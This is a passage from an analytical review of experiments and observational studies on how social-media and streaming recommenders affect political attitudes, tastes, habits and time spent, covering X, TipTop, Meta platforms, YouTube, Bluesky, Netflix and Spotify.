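Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who had moved to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed. The algorithm shows someone a post from an unfamiliar account, and the person follows it. By following, the person explicitly asks X for the account's posts, so the recommender has directly changed what they ask for. The request still applies after the recommendations stop, because the account's posts also arrive in the Following tab, where no algorithm selects them.

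The browser extension could detect this because it recorded both tabs, whichever one a person was using. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds was 9.0 percentage points (60 per cent) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This difference did not exist before the experiment. But only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most of them had probably started on the algorithmic feed, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

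Lasting follows may also explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who were used to the algorithmic feed had already followed accounts that it promoted, and they kept following them after the switch. Gauthier and colleagues' evidence that people keep following these accounts comes from this group. A more direct test would have moved people newly exposed to the algorithm back to the chronological feed and checked their follows and opinions some months later.

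The two groups may also be different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated and used X more often. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to even out such differences, the results held. They acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

It is less clear that anyone's preferences changed. Someone who follows a conservative activist may only have learned that the account exists, and may keep following it out of habit. Opinions about Trump or Ukraine are no easier to classify, since reading different claims about a criminal investigation can change people's minds about it without changing their preferences. The final survey also took place while people were still using their assigned feeds, so it couldn't show whether the new opinions would last after the recommendations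 stopped.

### Random posts for two million people

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a more drastic change on TipTop, the paper's name for a TikTok-like Indian app with about 200 million users. The experiment replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly selected posts, like the baseline in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, while 6 million others kept the usual feed. People on TipTop seldom follow each other, so old follows couldn't preserve the previous feed the way they may have on X.

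Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority. Kalra used the app's own labels to identify political posts and a Google tool to score how abusive they were. Over a month, the average person with the usual feed viewed 19 toxic posts. The random feed reduced this by 27 per cent, or about five posts. The effect varied because a random feed shows everyone a mix of all kinds of posts. The number fell from 38 to about 19 among people who had previously seen the most toxic content, but rose from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the least.

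People's sharing changed less than their viewing. The number of toxic posts they shared fell by 20 per cent, but the chance that they would share one after seeing it rose by 18 per cent. People who had seen little toxic content before the experiment did not share more of it when the random feed showed them more. Time on the app fell by 35 per cent. The people most interested in toxic posts cut their viewing the most and reported spending more time on other apps.

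People's appetite for toxic posts did not visibly weaken within the month, even though the supply had fallen. One would expect it to weaken if the algorithm had been sustaining it. Kalra concludes that people seek out posts that match their existing tastes. The higher sharing rate is consistent with that, but it could also mean that people like to share a certain number of toxic posts and had fewer to choose from.

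A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. The shifts in opinion on X ranged from 4.7 to 7.4 points, so a survey like this would probably have detected the largest but might have missed the smallest. People could also find toxic posts on the other apps they turned to, which would have reduced any effect of TipTop's feed on their attitudes.

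Kalra explains the results with a mathematical model in which the platform shows whatever amount of toxic content maximises engagement. Users decide what to share by weighing their own tastes against what other people will think of them. The feed can change their sense of what is socially acceptable, but Kalra assumes that their tastes never change. When Kalra fits the model to the data, a 1 per cent fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16 per cent.

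Kalra takes this as evidence that users' behaviour is largely "immalleable". The figure suggests that sharing responds weakly to exposure, but the model cannot test whether tastes change, because it attributes every change in sharing to other causes. The experiment also cannot rule out that an earlier version of the feed gave people a taste for toxic posts. If that taste was still there a month after the feed changed, it would look the same in the data as one they had brought with them.

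### Null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

The best-known evidence that feeds don't change political views comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election and published in 2023. One gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes two others, one that showed people less from politically like-minded sources and one that showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither made people's opinions less polarised.

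All three experiments removed something people were already used to. If switching the algorithm off on X had less effect because people kept following accounts they had followed while it was on, the same could have happened on Facebook. Kalra makes the related criticism that a chronological feed still depends on a social network shaped by the user's own preferences. Kalra also points out that participants had to opt in to these studies, so they may not have been typical.

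The timing of the chronological-feed experiment is another problem. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a response to that study, points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the algorithmic feed was therefore not Facebook's normal one, and it may have differed less than usual from the chronological feed.

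YouTube presents a different problem for researchers, because a person's choice of video affects the next recommendations. To deal with this, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built their own copy of the site and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. An earlier draft by Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, describes the method. Participants first answered questions, including some about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched a video on the topic, then chose the next one from four real YouTube videos, and so on for up to five videos. Some participants were offered mostly videos with the same political slant as the one they had just seen, while others were offered an even balance.

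The slanted recommendations affected which videos people chose and how long they spent on the site, but had little effect on their opinions. This may well be due to the short exposure, since people watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. It isn't because the slant was too weak, as it was stronger than YouTube's own. Liu and colleagues say that their design does not address long-term exposure or people who are particularly susceptible, and that YouTube could still radicalise people.

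### Moving hostile posts up and down

The Meta experiments changed the order of posts or the kind of source they came from, while *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted posts by what they said. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds before they appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four.

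The 1,256 participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder.

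These estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or more than 4 degrees. The symmetry is also surprising, because exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in one experiment and rose by only 23 per cent in the other. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in hostility between American parties. That comparison indicates the size of the effects but not how long they would last. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference was not detectable in the survey after the experiment.

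The study also offers some evidence on whether making people more hostile to the other party increases their engagement. If it does, those who saw extra hostile posts should have come back to X more often, but they averaged 1.53 sessions a day, against 1.65 in the control group. They reposted and liked a slightly larger share of posts, but all of these differences could be due to chance. Hostile posts also received no more engagement than moderate political ones. A week-long experiment could easily miss a small increase in engagement, so this is only weak evidence that X doesn't benefit from making people more hostile.

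In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X together. For six months around the 2024 US election, they gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that contradicted political stereotypes, or posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value.

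On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The clearest effects came from adding news (0.044 standard deviations) and from combining constructive posts with fewer toxic ones (0.042). Stray and colleagues consider their result similar to Piccardi and colleagues', although the 2.1-degree change in the earlier study was only in warmth towards the other party.

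Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three: polarisation, the quality of people's experiences on the platforms (slightly worse) and time spent. The alternatives reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If X was trying to maximise active time, its algorithm did worse than alternatives that also made people slightly less polarised. This is a reason to doubt that real recommenders reliably find the most profitable strategy, which Russell's argument tends to assume.

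In these experiments, researchers could change what a platform's algorithm produced but not the algorithm itself. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a 2026 study in *Nature*, led by William Brady, that used such feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each received one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often.

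The engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent relative to the chronological feed before the election, and by nearly 80 per cent after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Although the feed changed these beliefs about others, it didn't significantly change people's own posting, liking or sharing. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with the feed that restrained extreme users than with the engagement feed, which again suggests that predicted engagement is a poor guide to what people like.

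### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Chronological to algorithmic | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| X, switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithmic to chronological | None detected | No significant change |
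| TipTop (Kalra) | 8 million; over 8,000 surveyed | 1 month | Personalised to random | None detected | Time down 35% |
| Copy of YouTube (Liu and colleagues) | Nearly 9,000 | About 23 minutes | Balanced or slanted recommendations | Very small | Time spent changed |
| X, re-ranked (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1,256 | 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder to the other party | None detected |
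| Facebook, Reddit and X (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | 6 months | More constructive posts or news | Gap between parties down 1.5 degrees | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |
| Bluesky (Northwestern University) | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Chronological, engagement-based or less extreme | Engagement feed made others seem more hostile | Own posting, liking and sharing unchanged |

Much of the difference in results comes from whether the experiment switched the algorithm on or off. Experiments that replaced people's algorithmic feed with a chronological or random one found no change in political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found a change when they introduced people to an algorithm they hadn't been using. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised, but leaving the site also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which a chronological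 feed doesn't. The evidence that switching on a platform's own algorithm shifts opinions comes from about 1,200 people on one platform in one summer, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment elsewhere.

Piccardi and colleagues did change attitudes by making hostile posts less visible. Their extension moved these posts down even when they came from accounts the person followed, so having followed an account in the past no longer kept its hostile posts near the top of the feed. The kind of content may matter too. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argued that changing how much people see of each political side often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. That would explain why Piccardi and colleagues' result differed from Meta's, but not why adding news also reduced polarisation in Stray and colleagues' experiment, which didn't target hostile posts.

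Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different attitudes. On X, people's views on current issues changed in seven weeks, but their attachment to a party did not. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift. A study that measures only partisanship could miss a change in opinion. Liu and colleagues asked about gun control and the minimum wage and still found little effect, but Americans have argued about those issues for decades. They may have had less settled views in 2023 about investigations that were still in the news.

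Longer exposure doesn't obviously produce larger effects. Stray and colleagues altered feeds for six months, and attitudes changed no more than they did in one week of Piccardi and colleagues' treatment. But the treatments differed, and Stray and colleagues could not change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place. They think six months was long enough to show the full effect on an individual, because industry experience suggests that people adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. They did not test what would happen if a whole platform changed and people began posting different things in response.

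Many studies are also too small to detect the effects that others have found. In a simple comparison of two groups, detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 1,100 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.03 takes more than 17,000. Researchers can use fewer people if they survey them before and after, but a null result from a few thousand people is still compatible with an effect of the size that Stray and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that academic experiments face such practical limits. An effect that small could matter in a close election if a platform had it on millions of voters, even though it would barely matter to any one of them.

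Platforms also differ and keep changing. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of X's algorithm depend on the preferences of X's owner, and that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. X is an unusually political network. An algorithm that favoured both sides equally might not move average opinion.

### Why the algorithm chose those posts

None of these experiments tests whether an algorithm selected content *because* it would change people. To test that, researchers would have to vary what the algorithm is rewarded for, as well as which feed people receive.

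At least three explanations fit the data from X. The algorithm may have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts attract immediate reactions, which would fit the much higher number of likes in the algorithmic feed. People at the company may have adjusted the ranking in a way that favoured such posts. Or training may have favoured posts that made people more active on the platform later. All three would produce the same shift in opinion and the same new follows.

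The results from X give only limited support to Russell's version of the third explanation, in which people become more extreme and so more predictable. Average opinion moved in one direction and affective polarisation stayed the same. Views about the investigations into Trump do seem to have changed mostly among his more loyal supporters, so some people who already leaned one way may have moved further. But nobody measured whether their clicks became easier to predict.

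The Bluesky experiment comes closest to an answer because the researchers built the algorithm and knew its objective. According to Northwestern University, it ranked posts by predicted engagement. It made people see their network as more hostile, although nobody had designed it to do that, so the change in their beliefs looks like a by-product of this ranking.

A direct test would require training two versions of a recommender on the same platform, one rewarded only for the user's next response and the other for engagement over several months. Researchers could then check whether the second version showed more of the posts that change people's opinions, even when those posts got fewer clicks at first. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to rearrange the posts that X's algorithm has chosen, but only X can retrain the algorithm.

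## Experiments on live platforms: tastes, habits and time spent

In the experiments on political content, people's opinions changed little or not at all within a few weeks. Tastes in entertainment and the habit of opening an app may be easier to change, and companies have more to gain from changing them. Several large experiments have measured what people watch and listen to and how long they stay on a platform. In some cases, the measurements continued for weeks after the experiment ended.

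### A reminder to go to sleep

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the company's experiment with these clips. For about a week, the company raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of its users. The boost ended once a user had received one clip, so the campaign directly added at most one video to a feed of about 400 a day.

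The clips had the opposite of their intended effect. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the chosen group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the chosen group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher and its total use 2.18 per cent higher. Only 18 per cent of that group had received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the others, so the effect on each person reached must have been much larger. Among people who received a reminder because of the boost, it raised late-night use by an estimated 93 per cent. This effect is surprisingly large for one short clip, and the experiment needs to be repeated on another platform.

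The rise also outlasted the campaign. Eight weeks later, the chosen group's late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Its total use stayed almost 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

Luo and colleagues think the clips mattered mainly because of what the recommender learned from people's responses. In their model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit a group of users best, and m is the recommender's estimate of it, which also sets the share that the users see. If m is too low, people see few celebrity videos and so produce little evidence that they would like more. New evidence moves the estimate to

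new estimate = (1 − ω)m + ωθ

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is more informative. The model also assumes that changing the feed is costly, so the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

In an invented example, θ is 0.30, m is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.05. With ordinary use, ω is 0.2 and the estimate moves by 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the feed doesn't change. The campaign produces better evidence, which raises ω to 0.5 and moves the estimate by 0.10. The celebrity share then doubles to 0.20 and stays there after the boost ends.

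The main evidence for this explanation is that the feeds changed. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos took up a larger share, while less related ones, such as cars and books, took up a smaller one. People also became more likely to watch whatever the app showed them, in almost every category. This increase was no larger for categories close to celebrity content, which suggests that the clips hadn't worked as advertisements for celebrities. People didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, so they probably hadn't become fonder of the app in general, though Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule this out.

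Some details fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's feeds was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group, but the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6 per cent higher, which is odd if the system had discovered a hidden demand for celebrities. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so people may have received more games because they were awake at different hours. Luo and colleagues expected the largest change in people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

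Whatever the explanation, the experiment is not evidence of an incentivised shift. Staff chose to promote the clips, and their stated aim was to reduce late-night use, so training did not select the clips for increasing it. If the recommender then kept people up by showing them videos they were more likely to watch, it could have done so just by using better data to predict what they would watch.

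### Finding a taste or creating one

Luo and colleagues' model holds people's tastes (θ) constant, though the recommender's estimate of them can change. The model therefore cannot account for the possibility that the campaign created a taste. Kalra's model of the Indian app TipTop has the same limitation.

If tastes can change, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart. For example, suppose two populations watch chess clips. In the first, each person has a fixed chance of clicking on a clip, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, everyone starts with a chance of one half. Each click makes the next more likely, and each clip they skip makes it less likely, so that someone who has been shown n clips and clicked on k has a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of clicking on the next.

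A recommender can only discover tastes in the first population, while in the second it creates them. Yet if a platform shows everyone the same clips, it cannot tell from any number of click records which population it has, because every possible sequence of clicks and refusals, however long, has the same probability in both. This is a known property of a model called Pólya's urn. For example, the chance that a randomly chosen person clicks on the first two clips is one third in both populations. In the first, one third is the average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the second, it is ½ × ⅔, the chance of a first click multiplied by the chance of another click after it.

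A person's past choices may influence later ones, or people may differ in lasting ways that the data don't record. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) traces the general problem of telling these possibilities apart to work by the economist James Heckman in 1981.

Experiments can distinguish between these explanations because experimenters can change what people see, regardless of what those people would have chosen. For the sleep reminder, the company would have to vary what people saw independently of what the recommender learned. Each row of this table describes a possible test, with results relative to people who had no reminder.

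| Test | The system found an existing taste | The clip created a taste | The clip created a habit of late use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the clip, but stop the recommender learning from the response | Use returns to normal after the campaign | Use stays higher | Use stays higher |
| Give the updated feed to similar people who never saw the clip | Use rises | Little change at first | Little change at first |
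| Months later, offer a celebrity show and a rival show outside the app | No difference | More people choose the celebrity show | No difference |

Several of these could happen at once, and the tests would then show how much each contributed. The last test also requires that everyone know equally well what the two shows are like.

A person can also discover a taste that neither they nor the recommender knew about, as the man who had never seen a chess game did. Varying the number of clips people see would help distinguish discovery from a taste created by exposure. If one clip affects later choices as much as twenty do, discovery is the likelier explanation. If liking keeps growing with each clip, exposure is probably creating some of it.

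### What recommendations add on Netflix

Zielnicki and colleagues measured how much of people's viewing depends on recommendations at the moment of choice. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million American subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. In their model, a title's appeal to a person on a given day is

appeal = match between the person's current tastes and the title + recommendation bonus + chance

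The bonus applies only while the title is among the recommendations on the person's homepage. To separate the bonus from taste, the study uses small differences in what similar people saw, which exist because the recommender tries some titles at random.

People are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average subscriber is to watch it without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3 per cent of this difference to the system picking people who were already more likely to watch. Another 6.8 per cent is the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody, just by making the title more prominent. The remaining 41.9 per cent is the additional effect that a recommendation has on the people the system picks.

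Suppose 1 in 1,000 average subscribers would watch a certain dating show without a recommendation. The study's averages then imply that about 30 in 1,000 of those who get the recommendation would watch it. Of the 29 extra viewers, about 15 come from picking likely viewers, 2 from prominence and 12 from the stronger response of the people picked.

Better matching therefore seems to matter far more than prominence. But the model gives a title the same bonus for every person, so a stronger response counts as existing taste even when somebody is simply easier to sway. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say precisely how much the recommendations benefit viewers. Five of the six worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

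They also estimate that if Netflix replaced its recommender with random recommendations, the chance that a person watches anything on a given day would fall by 16 per cent. It would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everybody, and by 4 per cent if it used a standard method from about 2015. The random feed on TipTop had a larger effect, but Netflix subscribers can still search and continue a series they have started.

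Netflix tested the model in a five-week experiment. Eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and fewer from others. The model predicted fairly well which titles people would switch to, with a correlation of 0.86 between its predictions and the results.

The study doesn't measure lasting changes in taste. Its model calculates a person's current tastes from everything they have watched, so watching a sports film can raise the predicted appeal of a sports series. The film may have created an interest in sport or merely revealed one. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences develop than in separating the two. They don't report whether viewing stayed different after the five weeks, although such a large experiment was well suited to checking this.

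### After the recommendations stop

Spotify did follow its users afterwards. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying users who had never played or followed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts, mainly from each person's music listening. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

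The personalised row led to 28.9 per cent more podcast plays, because more people tried a podcast. It also reduced the diversity of podcast categories each listener heard by 11.5 per cent on a standard measure. Plays that began outside the home screen rose by 10.5 per cent, although the experiment changed only the home screen. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences. But someone who sees a podcast on the home screen and searches for it the next day may only have learned that it exists.

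The follow-up makes it less likely that the row changed people's preferences. Spotify removed it after the two weeks, and Holtz and colleagues tracked both groups until mid-July. The differences between the groups in the amount and variety of listening shrank quickly, and some vanished. The same was true for podcasts that people found outside the home screen. The personalised row had led many more people to try podcasts, but few of them seem to have kept listening as a result.

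However, the test was mild. The row disappeared once someone played or followed any podcast, so it could introduce people to podcasts but not keep recommending them. In late May, Spotify gave the personalised row to everybody, which left only three or four weeks for a clean comparison. Podcasts were also much less visible on the home screen after the experiment, so people who had newly come to like them had fewer reminders to listen.

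On the Chinese video app, the effect of a single clip lasted for weeks, possibly because the recommender kept updating on people's responses, while Spotify's row used only data from before the experiment. This would fit the view of Luo and colleagues that the system changed more than the people did. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Narrower tastes might not benefit Spotify. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier research on the app's users in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety keeps people on the app, a recommender optimized over a long enough period would be rewarded for broadening their tastes. But the earlier research was observational, so the pattern may arise because keen listeners both explore more and stay longer.

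### Wanting to open the app

These experiments measure use of a service mainly as a sign of how well its content suits people. But wanting to use the service is itself a preference, and it can change while tastes in content stay the same. The man on the train may like football and chess videos exactly as much as he did last year, yet now prefer to spend the journey on his phone rather than read the newspaper in his bag.

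Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured changes of this kind in about 2,000 American adults in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They define addiction as a combination of *habit formation*, in which using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and *self-control problems*, in which people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020, participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

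To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. This group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

People predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance and could have made them easier to earn by cutting down early. Their early reduction was only 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for somebody who takes full account of habits.

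To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them on the spot. Limits were optional, but 78 per cent of people set ones that restricted their use and kept using them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, even though the limits only took options away.

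Using both experiments, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the model includes the effect of habit. Giving in today makes people want to use the apps more tomorrow, when they may give in again. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade.

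Participants varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The brief also notes as limitations that the participants were volunteers, that the experiment took place early in the pandemic and that short-video feeds have grown greatly since then.

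A 2025 study by Allcott and other colleagues concerns well-being more than habit. It found that five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved people's emotional state by about 0.05 standard deviations. In the earlier experiment, paying people to cut their use had improved a related measure by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. People can apparently use an app more than they would like without being much worse off.

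These experiments don't isolate the effect of recommendations, because the researchers changed how long people used the apps, not what the apps showed them. A habit could form around messages from friends rather than recommendations. Some people may also have used their phones less afterwards because they had discovered something they preferred to do. Allcott and colleagues note that habit formation needn't be harmful and may reflect learning or investment that benefits people.

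Self-control problems still make engagement a poor guide to what people want. Someone may set a time limit on an app at noon and regret it when the app locks at midnight. A recommender trained on engagement learns from the choices people make at midnight. Even if the sleep-reminder campaign uncovered an existing taste for celebrity videos, its viewers may have wished the next morning that they had gone to bed.

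### Why habit is closest to engagement

If a user's habit of opening an app grows stronger, the answer to the third of the four questions, whether the lasting change raises engagement, is almost automatically yes, because opening the app is itself engagement. A new taste doesn't always benefit the platform, since someone who comes to love chess may delete the app.

The payment experiment gives a rough estimate of how much current use affects later use. People used the apps for about 20 hours less during the three paid weeks and about 11 hours less over the following six, so each hour they gave up reduced later use by about 33 minutes. If additional use strengthens a habit as much as reduced use weakens it, a system that counts the next six weeks would value an extra hour today at more than an hour and a half, while a myopic system would count only the first hour.

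Habits are also easier to detect in training than tastes. A company can reward a recommender for bringing people back without knowing why they return, and Kuaishou already trains its system on the time between visits.

It is much harder to show that training favoured a recommendation *because* it builds a habit. Using a platform builds the habit, and a myopic system already promotes use, so it could strengthen the habits of millions of people without ever being rewarded for their later visits. A myopic and a long-horizon system would therefore often choose the same videos, and the sign of an incentivised shift, giving up engagement now for more later, would seldom appear. It might appear if a system ended an evening's viewing while the person was still enjoying it, so that they would come back the next day.

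## What observation and surveys add

Most experiments on live platforms last a few weeks. Records of what people watch, rate and comment on go back years, so they might reveal slow changes that an experiment would miss. But they don't show what people would have done without the recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks up winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. A simple count attributes that click to the recommender, although the person might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had attributed roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity to recommenders, which probably overstates their effect.

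### Who reaches extreme channels

The same problem affects a long dispute about whether YouTube radicalises its viewers. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) used more than 72 million comments to track viewers over time. They compared large media channels with those of three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" entertains white supremacist ideas but denies supporting them, and the "Alt-right" supports them openly.

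Horta Ribeiro and colleagues identified people who had commented only on videos from the two milder groups, then looked for their later comments on Alt-right videos. Of those identified in 2017 whom they could still track a year later, about 12 per cent had commented on at least one Alt-right video, compared with about 5 per cent of people who started on the media channels. Roughly 40 per cent of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups. Few of them seem to have come to argue, since only 5 of the 900 comments the researchers checked by hand were critical of the video.

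This is good evidence that people moved, but not that recommendations caused the move. All three groups grew steeply after 2015, so there was more Alt-right material to find, and their hosts often appeared on one another's shows. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a viewer who starts from an Alt-lite channel and clicks on recommendations at random. The viewer came across an Alt-right channel within five steps about 1 time in 25 by following recommended channels, but only about 1 time in 2,000 by following recommended videos. The simulation used unpersonalised recommendations, and the researchers say it can't show what part the algorithm played.

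Many early audits had this weakness, according to Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022). An account with no history can't set off a feedback loop, so *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that such audits probably underestimate how often YouTube leads people to extreme channels. One remedy is to train fake accounts on partisan videos first. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* did this and scored the recommendations from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). They were heavily slanted from the start but hardly became more so as the accounts followed one recommendation after another. The average score went from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing ones.

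In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied real viewers instead. In the second half of 2020, a browser extension recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and what YouTube recommended to them. Only 15 per cent watched any video from an "alternative" channel, a category that includes the two milder groups, and 6 per cent watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. Heavy viewers tended to have expressed hostility towards women or Black people in a survey two years earlier.

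People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93 per cent of views of alternative videos and 85 per cent of views of extremist ones. About half of these views began with a link from outside YouTube. The researchers counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. They found this in 3 per cent of participants and 0.01 per cent of video visits.

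Three per cent is a small share, but on a platform with over 250 million American users, it could mean more than 7 million Americans within a few months. The figure is also a lower bound, partly because the extension didn't record viewing on phones.

Some subscriptions may result from earlier recommendations. In the experiment on X, the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Similarly, someone who discovered an extremist YouTube channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in the 2020 data as a person who sought out such videos. YouTube says it sharply cut recommendations of borderline content in 2019, so the data may come from after the period that mattered most. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that earlier recommendations may have contributed to the resentment that the survey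 measured.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's part from the viewer's own choices. Their method compares what a person watched with what the same person would have watched by simply accepting YouTube's suggestions:

1. Take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched. The researchers used 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, and deliberately included many who watched far-right videos.
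2. Have four bots, each with its own account, watch the first 60 videos. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. Let one bot continue with the next 60 videos that the person really watched. The other three follow YouTube's recommendations. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
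4. Score every video by the political slant of its channel, and subtract the average score of each recommendation-following bot from that of the bot copying the person.

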